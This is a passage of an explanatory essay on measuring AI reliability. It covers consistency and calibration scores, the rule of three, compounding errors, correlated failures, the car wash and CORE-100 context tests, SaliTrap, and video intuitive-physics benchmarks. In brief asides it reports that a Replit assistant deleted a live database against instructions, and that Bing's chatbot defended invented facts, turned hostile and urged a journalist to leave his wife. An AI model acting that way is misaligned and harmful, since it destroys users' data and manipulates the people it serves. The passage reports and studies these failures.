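The wording test has a smaller flaw. Paraphrases are supposed to keep the exact meaning of a request, but one of the paper's examples changes a traveller's three checked bags to three bags in total, which an airline would charge for differently. The main results used a different style of paraphrasing, but some of the lost accuracy may still come from requests whose meaning changed.

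The predictability score depends partly on accuracy, which the team meant to keep separate. An agent that always reports 90% confidence gets a Brier-based score of 0.67 if it succeeds at 60% of its tasks and 0.83 if it succeeds at 80%, even though it is no better at telling which tasks it will fail. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, whose accuracies on τ-bench were close to 60% and 80%, scored 0.69 and 0.84, so most of the gain could have come from accuracy alone. Some of it probably came from better self-assessment, because discrimination, which measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, was 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.72 for GPT-5.5.

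Nobody has measured people on the twelve metrics, which is the most serious gap in comparing them with agents. Rabanser and colleagues cite human accuracy above 90% on GAIA, compared with 79.2% for the best agent they tested. But nobody knows how often the same person would get the same question right five times, or how much a typo in the question would affect the answer. This would be awkward to measure because people remember the answers to questions they have already solved. The evaluator would need sets of similar questions, and would have to give the agents the same sets. Until somebody does this, there is good evidence that agents are inconsistent, but the claim that they are less consistent than people is an inference from accuracy and everyday experience.

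A more basic objection is that reliability needs no separate study, because a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a model that never fails is consistent by definition. But they reply that current models are far from that point, and that until they reach it, an owner needs to know whether someone can identify in advance the tasks on which they will fail. Their reply seems right for models with the scores above. Knowing where failures will occur would matter much less at a score of 99.99%, but showing that a machine has reached that score takes a great many trials.

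### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A machine that completes n trials without a failure may be excellent or may have been lucky. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So

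p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, an evaluator who sees no failures in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because any higher rate would have produced a failure at least 95% of the time.

Showing 99.9% reliability therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing 99.999% takes about 300,000. The cleaned version of τ-bench has 130 runs, five for each of 26 tasks. Even 130 overstates the evidence, because repeated runs of one task provide little information about other tasks. If each task counts as one trial, a perfect score would still be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 11% on new tasks of the same kind, so it couldn't establish even 90% reliability.

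Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Their benchmark was the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

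The required distance grows as the human standard gets stricter. The cars would need about 360 million miles if the standard were the rough figure of 0.83 for deaths in crashes without alcohol, and about 640 million if it were the 0.47 that Minnesota recorded in early 2026. One death along the way would raise the original requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

A death during a 275-million-mile test is also weak evidence that the car is worse than people. A car exactly as safe as the human standard has only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death, and a car twice as safe has a 22% chance. Even a car ten times as safe would fail about one time in four. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring the car's death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate requires roughly 100 deaths.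 Injuries and minor crashes happen much more often and allow an earlier estimate, provided that they are a good guide to deaths.

All of this assumes that the failure rate stays constant. Miles driven in dry weather provide little evidence of how the car will perform in snow, and a software update can make the car better or worse than it was during the earlier miles.

### A hundred steps in a row

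Agents that book trips or repair programs take many steps, so even a low failure rate per step can make the whole job likely to fail. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, and any error spoils the result, the chance of finishing correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To finish correctly 99% of the time, the agent would have to succeed at 99.99% of its steps, because 0.9999^100 is about 0.99.

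This calculation assumes that the agent never notices a mistake, yet some people have concluded from it that neural networks cannot complete long tasks. The next table keeps the error rate at 1% per step and varies only the share of errors that the agent catches and repairs before they do harm.

| Share of errors repaired | Uncorrected errors per step | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 37% |
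| Half | 1 in 200 | 61% |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |

An agent that repairs 99% of its errors does as well as one that makes a hundredth as many and repairs none. Airline crews make an error or two on a typical flight but almost always land safely, largely because they catch and correct their errors. So an evaluator can't infer success on a long task from accuracy on single steps, and has to test the whole task. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, tests whole tasks to measure the length of task that a model completes half the time.

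An agent may fail to correct an error because it does not recognise it, and a discrimination score near 0.5 suggests this risk. It may also be unable to undo the action. In 2025, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and noticing the mistake a second later would not have restored the data.

Errors can also make further errors more likely, so the true chance of success is lower than calculated. When Microsoft released a preview of its Bing chatbot in 2023, users found that in long conversations it defended invented facts and became hostile, and in one it urged a journalist to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length. Rabanser and colleagues list the growth of errors over long sessions as an open question. Their fault test covers only faults in the agent's tools, and none of their twelve metrics isolates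 how well an agent recovers from its own mistakes.

A person who reviews the work can correct the errors instead. Rabanser and colleagues think this is why programmers took up AI coding assistants so widely while the assistants were still unreliable. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful when a person reviews its work but unacceptable when it works alone.

### Copies that fail together

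Adding checkers helps less when they make the same mistakes. If three people answer a question independently and each is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are, which happens 2.8% of the time. But if three copies of one model all give the same wrong answer on a particular tenth of the questions, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and adding more copies doesn't lower that rate.

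Real models fall between these cases, because their answers vary from run to run. Repeated runs can also be used for voting, which can remove errors that vary between runs but not errors a model makes every time. Suppose 101 copies of each of the two agents with 60% accuracy vote on every task. The agent with a 60% chance of success at every task rises to about 98% accuracy, while the agent that always fails the same four tasks in ten stays at 60%.

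This partly reverses the usual preference for consistency. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an owner can find a fixed set of failures, repair them, or keep the agent away from such tasks. That is true if the owner can recognise those tasks beforehand. If not, the inconsistent agent may be the better choice, at least for questions where the owner can run several copies and take the most common answer before anybody acts.

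People are less likely to fail together than copies of a model are, because they have learned from different teachers and made different mistakes. But their errors aren't fully independent. In a well-known 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, then ran a million tests on each version. The programs were individually very reliable, but several of them failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, apparently because the programmers had found the same parts of the problem hard. Using models from different companies doesn't make errors fully independent either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the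 time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

Shared failures also weaken the evidence from a clean record. Suppose a city installs a new kind of temporary traffic light, and each human driver has one chance in 1,000 of misreading it. If 1,000 drivers pass, about one will get it wrong. Now suppose a fleet of 1,000 identical cars has one chance in 1,000 of sharing a flaw that makes every car misread the light. The average number of failures is the same, but the fleet will usually have none and occasionally have 1,000. For a flaw like this, the n in the rule of three is closer to the number of different situations the fleet has met than to the number of miles it has driven. Engineers can repair the flaw in every car at once, but the repaired cars then run software that drove none of those miles.

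## Testing whether a system takes context into account

To test whether a system takes context into account, an evaluator needs a situation in which an unstated fact changes the right answer. Evaluators usually describe an attractive action, such as walking to a shop 50 metres away, and include a hidden constraint, an unstated fact that rules the action out. A system that overlooks the constraint picks the attractive action and fails. It is harder to ensure that a system can't pass while overlooking the constraint, and many tests have failed to do so.

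### Winograd schemas

The best-known early test is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern set out in 2012. It consists of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The reader has to decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer to the suitcase, though the grammar stays the same. A program without knowledge of how objects fit inside one another should get only one of the two right.

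In a 2016 competition, the best program correctly identified what 58% of the pronouns referred to, not far above guessing. By 2019, several systems exceeded 90%. These were language models trained on huge amounts of text and then on tens of thousands of sentences like those in the test, which crowd workers had written for the purpose.

This success settled little, as Davis and Morgenstern themselves argued in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a 2022 history they wrote with Vid Kocijan and others. Some sentences could be solved by word association. If a racing car passes a school bus because "it" was going fast, a program can choose the racing car just because "fast" often occurs near "racing car". The sentences were also on the web, so they could have been in models' training data. And most evaluators scored each sentence separately, which discarded the test's best safeguard,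 its use of paired sentences. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave credit in 2021 only for getting both versions of a sentence right, scores fell.

### The car wash question

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon posted that he had asked four chatbots whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, given that he wanted to wash his car. All four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

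The question spread quickly, and within days Wunderlich reported a larger trial in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. His company, Opper, sells access to many developers' models through one connection. He gave each model the question with no other instructions and required it to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a written reason. On one try each, 11 of the 53 models chose to drive. The other 42 chose to walk, mostly explaining that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel.

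Wunderlich then asked every model the question ten more times. Only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three of Google's Gemini models. Two were right eight times and GPT-5 seven times. Another 12 were right between one and six times, and 33 were never right. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, had passed the single try by arguing, bizarrely, that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs it made the same argument but recommended walking every time.

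Ten right answers in a row are too few to show that a system is highly reliable. A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the five systems with a perfect score, had once recommended walking.

Another commenter there called the test rigged because it used models that don't reason at length before they answer. This is partly fair, since Wunderlich used each provider's default settings and some models reason very little by default. But he also included models built to reason first, including Kimi K2 Thinking, which was right twice, and Sonar Reasoning Pro, which was never right. A better objection is that the 53 models are a poor sample. Twelve came from OpenAI and nine from Anthropic, and many of these were older or smaller versions that few people would choose for advice, so the result of five out of 53 reflects Opper's catalogue more than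 the state of the art.

Many people suspected that humans would fail the question too. Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, put it to 10,000 people with the same two choices, and 71.5% chose to drive. Seven of the 53 models did better than that in the ten-run test, and 46 did worse. (Wunderlich's text gives 48, which doesn't match his own scores.)

The human score of 71.5% is hard to interpret. Rapidata finds its participants inside mobile apps, where people can answer a short question instead of watching an advertisement, and they gain nothing by answering correctly. If 57% of participants tapped a button at random and the rest read the question and got it right, the result would also be 71.5%. The forced choice also prevented puzzled participants from asking where the car is, which would have been the most sensible reply. One Hacker News reader concluded that either the survey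 or the question was flawed. Attentive people would probably score well above 71.5%, but nobody can work out from these data how far above.

Wunderlich also wrote that GPT-5, with seven right answers in ten, was about as reliable as the average person. But GPT-5's figure is a success rate over repeated runs, while the survey counted each person once, so it doesn't show how consistently any one person would answer.

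### Asking each question twice

A model that answers "drive" may have taken into account that the car must be at the car wash, or it may recommend driving for any errand. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right ten times out of ten, while the newer and larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times. Wunderlich's data don't show which explanation accounts for the small model's score.

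Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, propose testing whether a model takes context into account by changing one fact and asking again. If the person is instead going to the car wash to buy a gift card, a model that took the car into account will now recommend walking, while one that always recommends driving will not change its answer.

Their benchmark, CORE-100, contains 100 such pairs. In one pair, the object to be moved is a couch too heavy to carry in one version and a lamp in the other. The two versions of a scenario differ in length by a quarter of a word on average, so little else could affect a model's answer. The team used Claude to draft the scenarios. Five people from a pool of 22 trained annotators then judged each version, and none saw both versions of a scenario in the same round. The team kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the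 best action in each version and two auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed. Of 141 candidates, 100 passed.

Ten models then chose between the two actions, seven times for each version. The team calculated two shares for every model. The first, pA, is how often it took the constrained action (driving, in the car wash example) when the constraint applied. The second, pR, is how often it took the same action after the constraint was gone. Selectivity is the difference:

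S = pA − pR

A perfect system has a selectivity of 1. A system that always drives has a pA of 1 and a pR of 1, so its selectivity is 0.

| | pA | pR | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| A system that always takes the constrained action | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

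Suppose Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the human raters each answer both versions of all 100 scenarios once, one version where a constraint applies and one where it doesn't. Opus 4.6 misses no constraint that applies but obeys 18 that don't, which makes 18 errors in 200 answers. GPT-5.4 misses eight and obeys 31 that don't apply, for 39 errors. The raters miss four and obey ten that don't apply, for 14 errors. Testing only the versions where the constraint applies would put Opus 4.6 ahead of people and GPT-5.4 four points behind them. When both versions are counted, Opus 4.6 is slightly behind people and GPT-5.4 is far behind. The last digit of some differences reflects rounding.

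Li and colleagues also work out how far the one-sided score misleads. Averaging the accuracy on the two kinds of question gives ½(pA + 1 − pR). Subtracting this from pA leaves

½ × (pR − (1 − pA)),

which is half the difference between the rate of obeying absent constraints and the rate of missing real ones. The one-sided score is therefore too generous to any system that errs mainly on the side of caution. That was true of all ten models, by 4 to 11 percentage points, with GPT-5.4 gaining the most.

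Selectivity weights the two errors equally, but one can be much more harmful than the other. Driving 50 metres for a gift card wastes a little petrol, while arriving at a tyre shop without the car wastes the whole trip. In medicine, a missed constraint can be far worse than an unnecessary precaution. Someone choosing a model for a particular job would therefore want to see pA and pR separately.

The models' remaining errors are concentrated in what Li and colleagues call presence constraints, which require some object to be at the destination. The ten models chose the right action 73% of the time under presence constraints, compared with 92% to nearly 100% under other kinds, such as a shop that doesn't offer the service or a tool that can't do the job. GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time on presence constraints and made no errors on the others. When asked whether to walk or drive across the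 street to have new tyres put on the car, the models correctly chose driving only 46% of the time on average. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on the 16 presence scenarios, so not all language models have this weakness.

An earlier and broader benchmark by the same team, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), showed the same weakness. It has 500 prompts, and 14 models answered each one ten times in free text. They were right 84% of the time when a constraint applied, but only 62% when it was a presence constraint. On a set of 19 scenarios, accuracy rose from 70% to 84% as the team weakened the misleading clue, for example by moving the car wash from 50 metres to two miles away. HOB also has versions of its prompts without the constraint, but most change much more than one fact. When the team audited 100 of those pairs, only four met the standard it later set for CORE-100.

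Grading can create errors of its own. Evaluators often have a language model mark free-form answers, and they tell it what the question is testing. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a description of the hidden constraint and had it mark CORE-100 answers. It marked as wrong 95 of the 96 correct answers to the constraint-free versions. When it had only the question and the correct answer, its marks were right for all 480 responses in the trial.

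### Why the raters' score is too high

Li and colleagues rightly call their human figure optimistic. They used the same ratings to calculate it and to decide which scenarios to keep in the test. They removed scenarios that divided the raters, so the raters were almost certain to do well on the rest.

The raters' selectivity also rose during construction, from 0.80 on the 54 scenarios that passed in the first round to about 0.94 on the 46 that passed in later rounds. The team had repaired many of the later scenarios and had the same pool of people rate them again, so some raters had already seen an earlier version. The repairs may have made the scenarios clearer, but familiarity may also have helped.

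The gap between people and the best models is small. Li and colleagues report that nine of the ten models were less selective than the raters. But the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 0.74 to 0.89, which includes the raters' 0.87, and the intervals for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek R1 also include it. A new group of people might well score below all three models. The safest reading is that when the team collected the answers in July 2026, the best models were roughly level with careful people on short written scenarios of this kind, and several widely used models were clearly worse.

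Matching human performance at this standard is still far from high reliability. By the rule of three, even a perfect record on 100 scenarios is compatible with missing up to 3% of new ones. The format also makes the task easier, because each question names the two possible actions and describes the situation in a sentence or two. The system therefore knows that it has a choice to make and has few facts to search. Outside the test, a person has to notice the relevant fact first, as the son did when he saw the hearse and turned back.

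### How the constraint enters the decision

CORE-100 records only which action a model chose. To see how strongly it leaned towards that action, Li and colleagues turned to seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. With these models a researcher can read off the exact probability of each possible next word. The team calculated a score:

s = ln(probability of "walk") − ln(probability of "drive")

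A positive score means the model is more likely to answer "walk" than "drive", and zero means the two answers are equally likely. At a score of +4.9, "walk" is about 134 times as likely as "drive".

The team then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for trips to a car wash and a coffee shop. The right answer for the coffee shop depends on the distance, but for the car wash it is always to drive. If the constraint governed a model's decision about the car wash, its score would therefore be below zero at every distance and should not change as the distance grows.

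None of the seven models behaved like that. Their preference for walking to the car wash started lower than their preference for walking to get coffee, but it weakened with distance in much the same way. The results for four of the models show this pattern.

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | First distance at which it drives for coffee | First distance at which it drives to the car wash |
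|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | none up to 100 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

When the car needs washing, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B switches from walking to driving at 2 km instead of 5 km, so it does respond to this constraint. But at short distances, its preference for walking still outweighs the constraint. Li and colleagues say the constraint shifts the decision without controlling it.

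GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, answers the car wash question correctly at every distance. Its score still falls as the distance grows, like the other models' scores. It answers correctly because its preference for walking is so weak that a modest push toward driving is enough to overcome it. On a standard test, it would have looked like the only model that understood the problem. In Wunderlich's trial, where it had to write a reason, it was right one time in ten.

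Three things limit what the sweep can show. First, the team measured the match between the two curves by their correlation, which was at least 0.80 for every model. Any two curves that fall steadily over the same range will correlate strongly, so the better evidence is that the car wash curves aren't flat. Second, the models had to answer without reasoning beforehand. That may explain why GPT-OSS-20B favours walking over driving to get coffee 100 km away, and a model that reasons first may answer differently. Third, Li and colleagues compared the models with an ideal reasoner and didn't run the sweep on people. If 28.5% of app users choose to walk at 50 metres and fewer would at 50 kilometres, the curve for people isn't flat either.

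### Traps that models had already failed

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 items. SaliTrap kept scenarios on which a model failed, whereas CORE-100 kept those on which people agreed. Each item is a request for help with something impossible, and includes numbers that suggest a calculation. Examples might include working out how many trips it takes to carry water with a slotted spoon, or how to fit a petrol stop into a journey in a battery-electric car.

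The team built the items by trial and error. A language model wrote candidates based on a set of human-made examples, and a strong reasoning model tried to answer them. If the trap in an item led it to a wrong answer, the item could be kept. If it detected the trap, another model rewrote the question to hide the trap better, and the process repeated.

Twelve models then attempted the final set. To pass an item, a model had to point out the impossibility and refuse to produce a plan that ignored it. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 54.8% of the items. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%, and eight of the twelve passed fewer than 30%. Models did worse on items with more numbers, and worst when a tool lacked a property the job required, like the spoon with holes.

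These scores can't be used to estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, though they look alarming next to those on CORE-100. The test consists of questions that one strong model got wrong, so it will be hard for similar models. Wu and colleagues state that they built it to expose weaknesses, not to measure how common they are in everyday use. They also tested no people, so there is no human score for comparison.

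Some of the failures are also debatable. In 13.5% of its answers, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the request was impossible but went along with it anyway. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did so in 44% of its answers, more often than it passed. SaliTrap's rules fail an answer that warns the user clearly and then does the arithmetic, just as they fail a plan with no warning, although the answer with the warning may be quite useful and much less harmful.

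Wu and colleagues took the questions that had drawn those half-aware answers from four models and asked each one again in three ways. One version hinted that the model should check whether the task was feasible, another revealed the trap, and the third dropped the task and asked only about the fact. All four models answered correctly in more than 90% of cases when the trap was revealed or when they were asked only about the fact. Two of them also did so when given the hint.

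Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it during a task. That fits the car wash question, since few people doubt that a language model knows a car wash needs a car. But the experiment covers only cases in which the model had already shown some awareness of the problem. For Claude Opus 4.6, those were 13% of all items, while it failed outright on 41%. The result is therefore weaker evidence about failures in which the model showed no awareness of the problem, which users are least likely to catch.

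### What prompting repairs

If a model has the knowledge but doesn't use it, better instructions might be enough to fix that. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested this on the car wash question with Claude Sonnet 4.5, running each set of instructions 20 times.

| Instructions added to the question | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| "You are an expert advisor" or similar | 0 |
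| The advisor role, plus facts about the user, including that the car is parked in the driveway | 6 |
| The advisor role, plus an order to write out the situation, task, action and result | 17 |
| The role, the facts and the written steps together | 19 |

Having the model write out the task helped more than giving it the relevant facts. Jo attributes this to the way a language model produces its answer one piece at a time, with each piece depending on the text so far. In all 17 successes, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, which leads naturally to "drive". In the three failures, it had described the task as getting the person there.

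The repair was much less reliable inside a longer prompt. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right 100 times out of 100 with the same short instructions. But when Jo put the steps inside the 60-line prompt of a commercial interview-coaching product, the model was right in none of 20 runs with one user profile and six of 20 with another. The long prompt also contained instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encouraged the model to give its answer first. In one run, it recommended walking and then wrote an analysis that correctly identified the need for the car.

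Jo tested one question, on one developer's models, using a product that Jo had built. Jo also didn't test a gift-card version, so some instructions may just have made the model more likely to recommend driving. Wu and colleagues' prompting results have the same limitation. An instruction to check feasibility first substantially raised SaliTrap scores for both models they tried, but every SaliTrap item contains a trap, so a model that had become more likely to call any request infeasible would have improved just as much.

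Li and colleagues ran the check that both studies lack. They gave four models three kinds of instruction (to think step by step, to list the conditions that must hold, and to break the goal into parts) and measured selectivity each time. Only one of the 12 combinations produced an improvement that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, which was that breaking the goal into parts raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.88. Listing the conditions left GPT-5.4's pA almost unchanged and raised its pR by 0.05, so the model did slightly worse overall.

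A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most important object or place was unavailable, made DeepSeek R1 much more likely to act on constraints that were not there. Its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53, while its accuracy on the constrained versions stayed the same. A test without constraint-free versions would have made the instruction look harmless.

The evidence against prompting is mixed. On HOB, where models answer freely, listing the conditions raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 got right all ten times from 66% to 75%, with gains on both kinds of question. Li and colleagues can't say which difference between the two tests explains the conflict. Stating the constraint also helped the models that often missed it. For example, adding that the couch was too heavy to carry raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points more than adding an irrelevant clause about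 the colour of its cover. But this only helps users who have already thought of the constraint, and they have little need for the advice.

### SimpleBench

Most of the models in these studies date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. For newer models, the best available evidence comes from SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about space, time and social situations. In one published question, somebody adds ice cubes to a frying pan minute by minute, and the model must say how many whole cubes are left. The answer is zero because the pan is frying an egg and the ice has melted, although the question looks like an arithmetic problem. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the test has 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs.

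People averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, while the best model scored 41.7% when the test appeared in 2024. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4%, according to the leaderboard of SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*. Claude Fable reached 81.9% in June 2026, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. By 8 September, Claude Fable 5.1 had 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro had 86.5%, both above the human average, according to a copy of the leaderboard in *SimpleBench* (2026) by the browser company Tabbit. The introduction on SimpleBench's own site still lists Claude Fable as the top model, with a score below the human average.

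The human score comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, for a total of 225 answers, or about one per question. Even if the nine were typical, the margin of error would be roughly five percentage points either way. On an early version of the site, the test's creator, Philip, claimed that English speakers could score 90% or more. Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points is therefore too small to show that it beats people at these questions, though it has clearly caught up with this group.

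The standard prompt also gives the models some help by telling them that they are expert reasoners who always pick the most realistic answer, which is close to a warning that the obvious sum may be wrong. SimpleBench has no paired versions of its questions, so the score doesn't show how a model would answer if the pan were cold and the ice still whole.

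## Testing whether a system understands physical events

The frying-pan question describes its scene in words, so a model may answer it from what people have written about ice and hot pans. A robot or a car gets pictures from a camera and has to work out what the objects it sees will do. Most tests of physical understanding therefore use video. Some test whether a system can tell possible events from impossible ones, while in others it has to predict an outcome, measure a movement or generate the rest of a scene.

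### Surprise as a number

Psychologists developed the violation-of-expectation test for babies, who can't answer questions. A baby watches two nearly identical scenes. In one, a ball rolls behind a screen and is still there when the screen comes down. In the other, the ball has vanished. If babies look longer at the second scene, researchers take this as a sign that the babies expected the ball to be there.

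The same test works on a neural network that predicts video, with its prediction error in place of looking time. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues applied it to V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025). V-JEPA's encoder turns a short stretch of video into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which can record that something round is moving left without recording every detail of the background. Its predictor then estimates the representation of a part of the video it hasn't been given. During training, the computer hides parts of ordinary videos and adjusts the network to reduce the prediction error, without any labels for which events are possible.

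To calculate surprise, the researchers give the model a few frames, have it predict the representation of the next few, and compare the prediction with the representation of what actually came next:

surprise = sum of |predicted number − actual number|

They repeat this throughout the video and take the average. The model passes a pair of videos if its average is higher for the impossible one, so guessing would score 50%.

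V-JEPA, a network trained on about two million ordinary videos, scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes in which objects may vanish, jump from place to place or change shape. It had no training on the test. Untrained copies of the network scored close to 50%, as did Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro when Garrido and colleagues asked it in words which video was impossible. The researchers concluded that a network can learn some basic physics from videos, without anyone building it in.

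The score depends heavily on comparing matched videos. In the scenes about vanishing objects, V-JEPA's average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones, and it typically varied by more than that from scene to scene. The model could pick the impossible video in a pair because almost everything else in the two videos was the same. Judging a single video was harder, and for that task the team got better results from the video's highest surprise than from its average.

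V-JEPA also did much worse on two other benchmarks, scoring 66% and 62%, even though the team chose the number of input frames that gave the best result for each physical principle. It scored close to chance on solidity (objects can't pass through each other) and collisions, the principles a robot arm would need most.

### IntPhys 2

Much of the same Meta group then built a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It replaces the plain scenes with realistic ones that have shadows, textures and, in the hardest set, objects shaped like real things. Many of the videos use a moving camera, which can hide an object by turning away from it. Objects also stay out of sight for longer, so a system has to remember them.

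Both versions of the test use sets of four videos. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that may have a brick on it. The ball should bounce off the brick if there is one and roll on otherwise. Two videos show these outcomes and two show them swapped. Each movement is therefore possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a model can't pass just because one kind of movement is harder for it to predict.

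| | First IntPhys | IntPhys 2, held-out videos |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B, from Nvidia | 85.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 56.1% |
| People, majority of three | – | 92.4% |

Meta keeps the answers to the 344 held-out videos private so they can't end up in training data. With so few videos, pure guessing would usually score between 45% and 55%, so even the best models here score barely above guessing.

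Bordes and colleagues changed many things at once, so it's unclear which change caused V-JEPA's fall from 98% to 55%. Limited memory is a likely cause, because V-JEPA processes three or four seconds of video at a time and the new videos last about ten. A model that has lost track of the ball can't detect that the ball failed to return, even if it understands physics well.

The human figure of 92%, like the 100% on ARC-AGI-2, comes from a panel. Three people rated each video from "completely implausible" to "very plausible", and the team took the majority. If the raters' errors were independent, a majority would be right 92% of the time when each person was right 83% of the time. If they all made the same errors, individual accuracy would also be 92%. Actual individual accuracy is probably somewhere between the two. Even 92% seems low for noticing that solid things don't pass through each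 other. Some of the errors must come from the task, because people watched up to 96 short simulations and an object might do something impossible while half hidden.

A later experiment suggests that video models contain more physical information than these scores indicate. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) left the parameters of several models unchanged and trained a small extra network, called a readout, to judge plausibility from each model's representations. They counted a set of four videos as correct only if both possible videos scored above both impossible ones, which would happen one time in six by guessing. The best result was 73.9% of sets correct. However, the readout was trained on labelled IntPhys 2 videos, and the figure is for the model's best-performing layer. The result is good evidence that the models contain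 the information, but much weaker evidence that a system would use it on its own.

### What else raises the surprise score

A prediction can be wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with physics, and three studies from 2026 suggest that this happens often.

In the conference poster *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026) mirrored videos from two benchmarks, turned them upside down and played them in reverse. A falling ball is still physically possible in a mirror image, but usually not when the video is upside down or reversed. On one benchmark, V-JEPA's measured surprise rose for the upside-down and reversed videos, as it should. On IntPhys, where the model had scored 98%, its measured surprise rose for the mirror images but not for the upside-down or reversed videos.

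Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, dropped a simulated ball towards either a solid platform or a gap. The ball then either stopped at the height of the platform, which is physically possible only when the platform is there, or kept falling, which is possible only over the gap. V-JEPA 2's average surprise was higher when the ball stopped, with or without a platform beneath it. The model would therefore have appeared to understand support if tested only with the gap, and to have physics backwards if tested only with the platform.

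Hristov and colleagues also tried to use surprise as an alarm. They chose the threshold that best separated possible from impossible events in one set of scenes and applied it to new ones. Its accuracy was 53.9%, with possible and impossible events weighted equally, and it raised a false alarm on about 69% of the possible events, including every ball that landed normally on the platform. The surprise score may therefore be useful for comparing two carefully matched videos, but it is not yet reliable enough to alert a robot when something has gone wrong.

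The surprise may also be in the wrong part of the picture. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation became visible, then compared the surprise there with the surprise over the whole video. For an early version of a model trained on video from babies' head cameras, the two measures gave different results on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of those, the whole-video score was correct even though surprise at the violation itself was lower for the impossible video, so the model passed for the wrong reason. This version was right on fewer than half the pairs by either measure. By the end of the model's training, the two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs. A different model, which was fully trained, fell from about 80% to 54% correct on scenes about continuous movement when Xu and Cai counted only the surprise at the violation.

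### Pairs that need opposite answers

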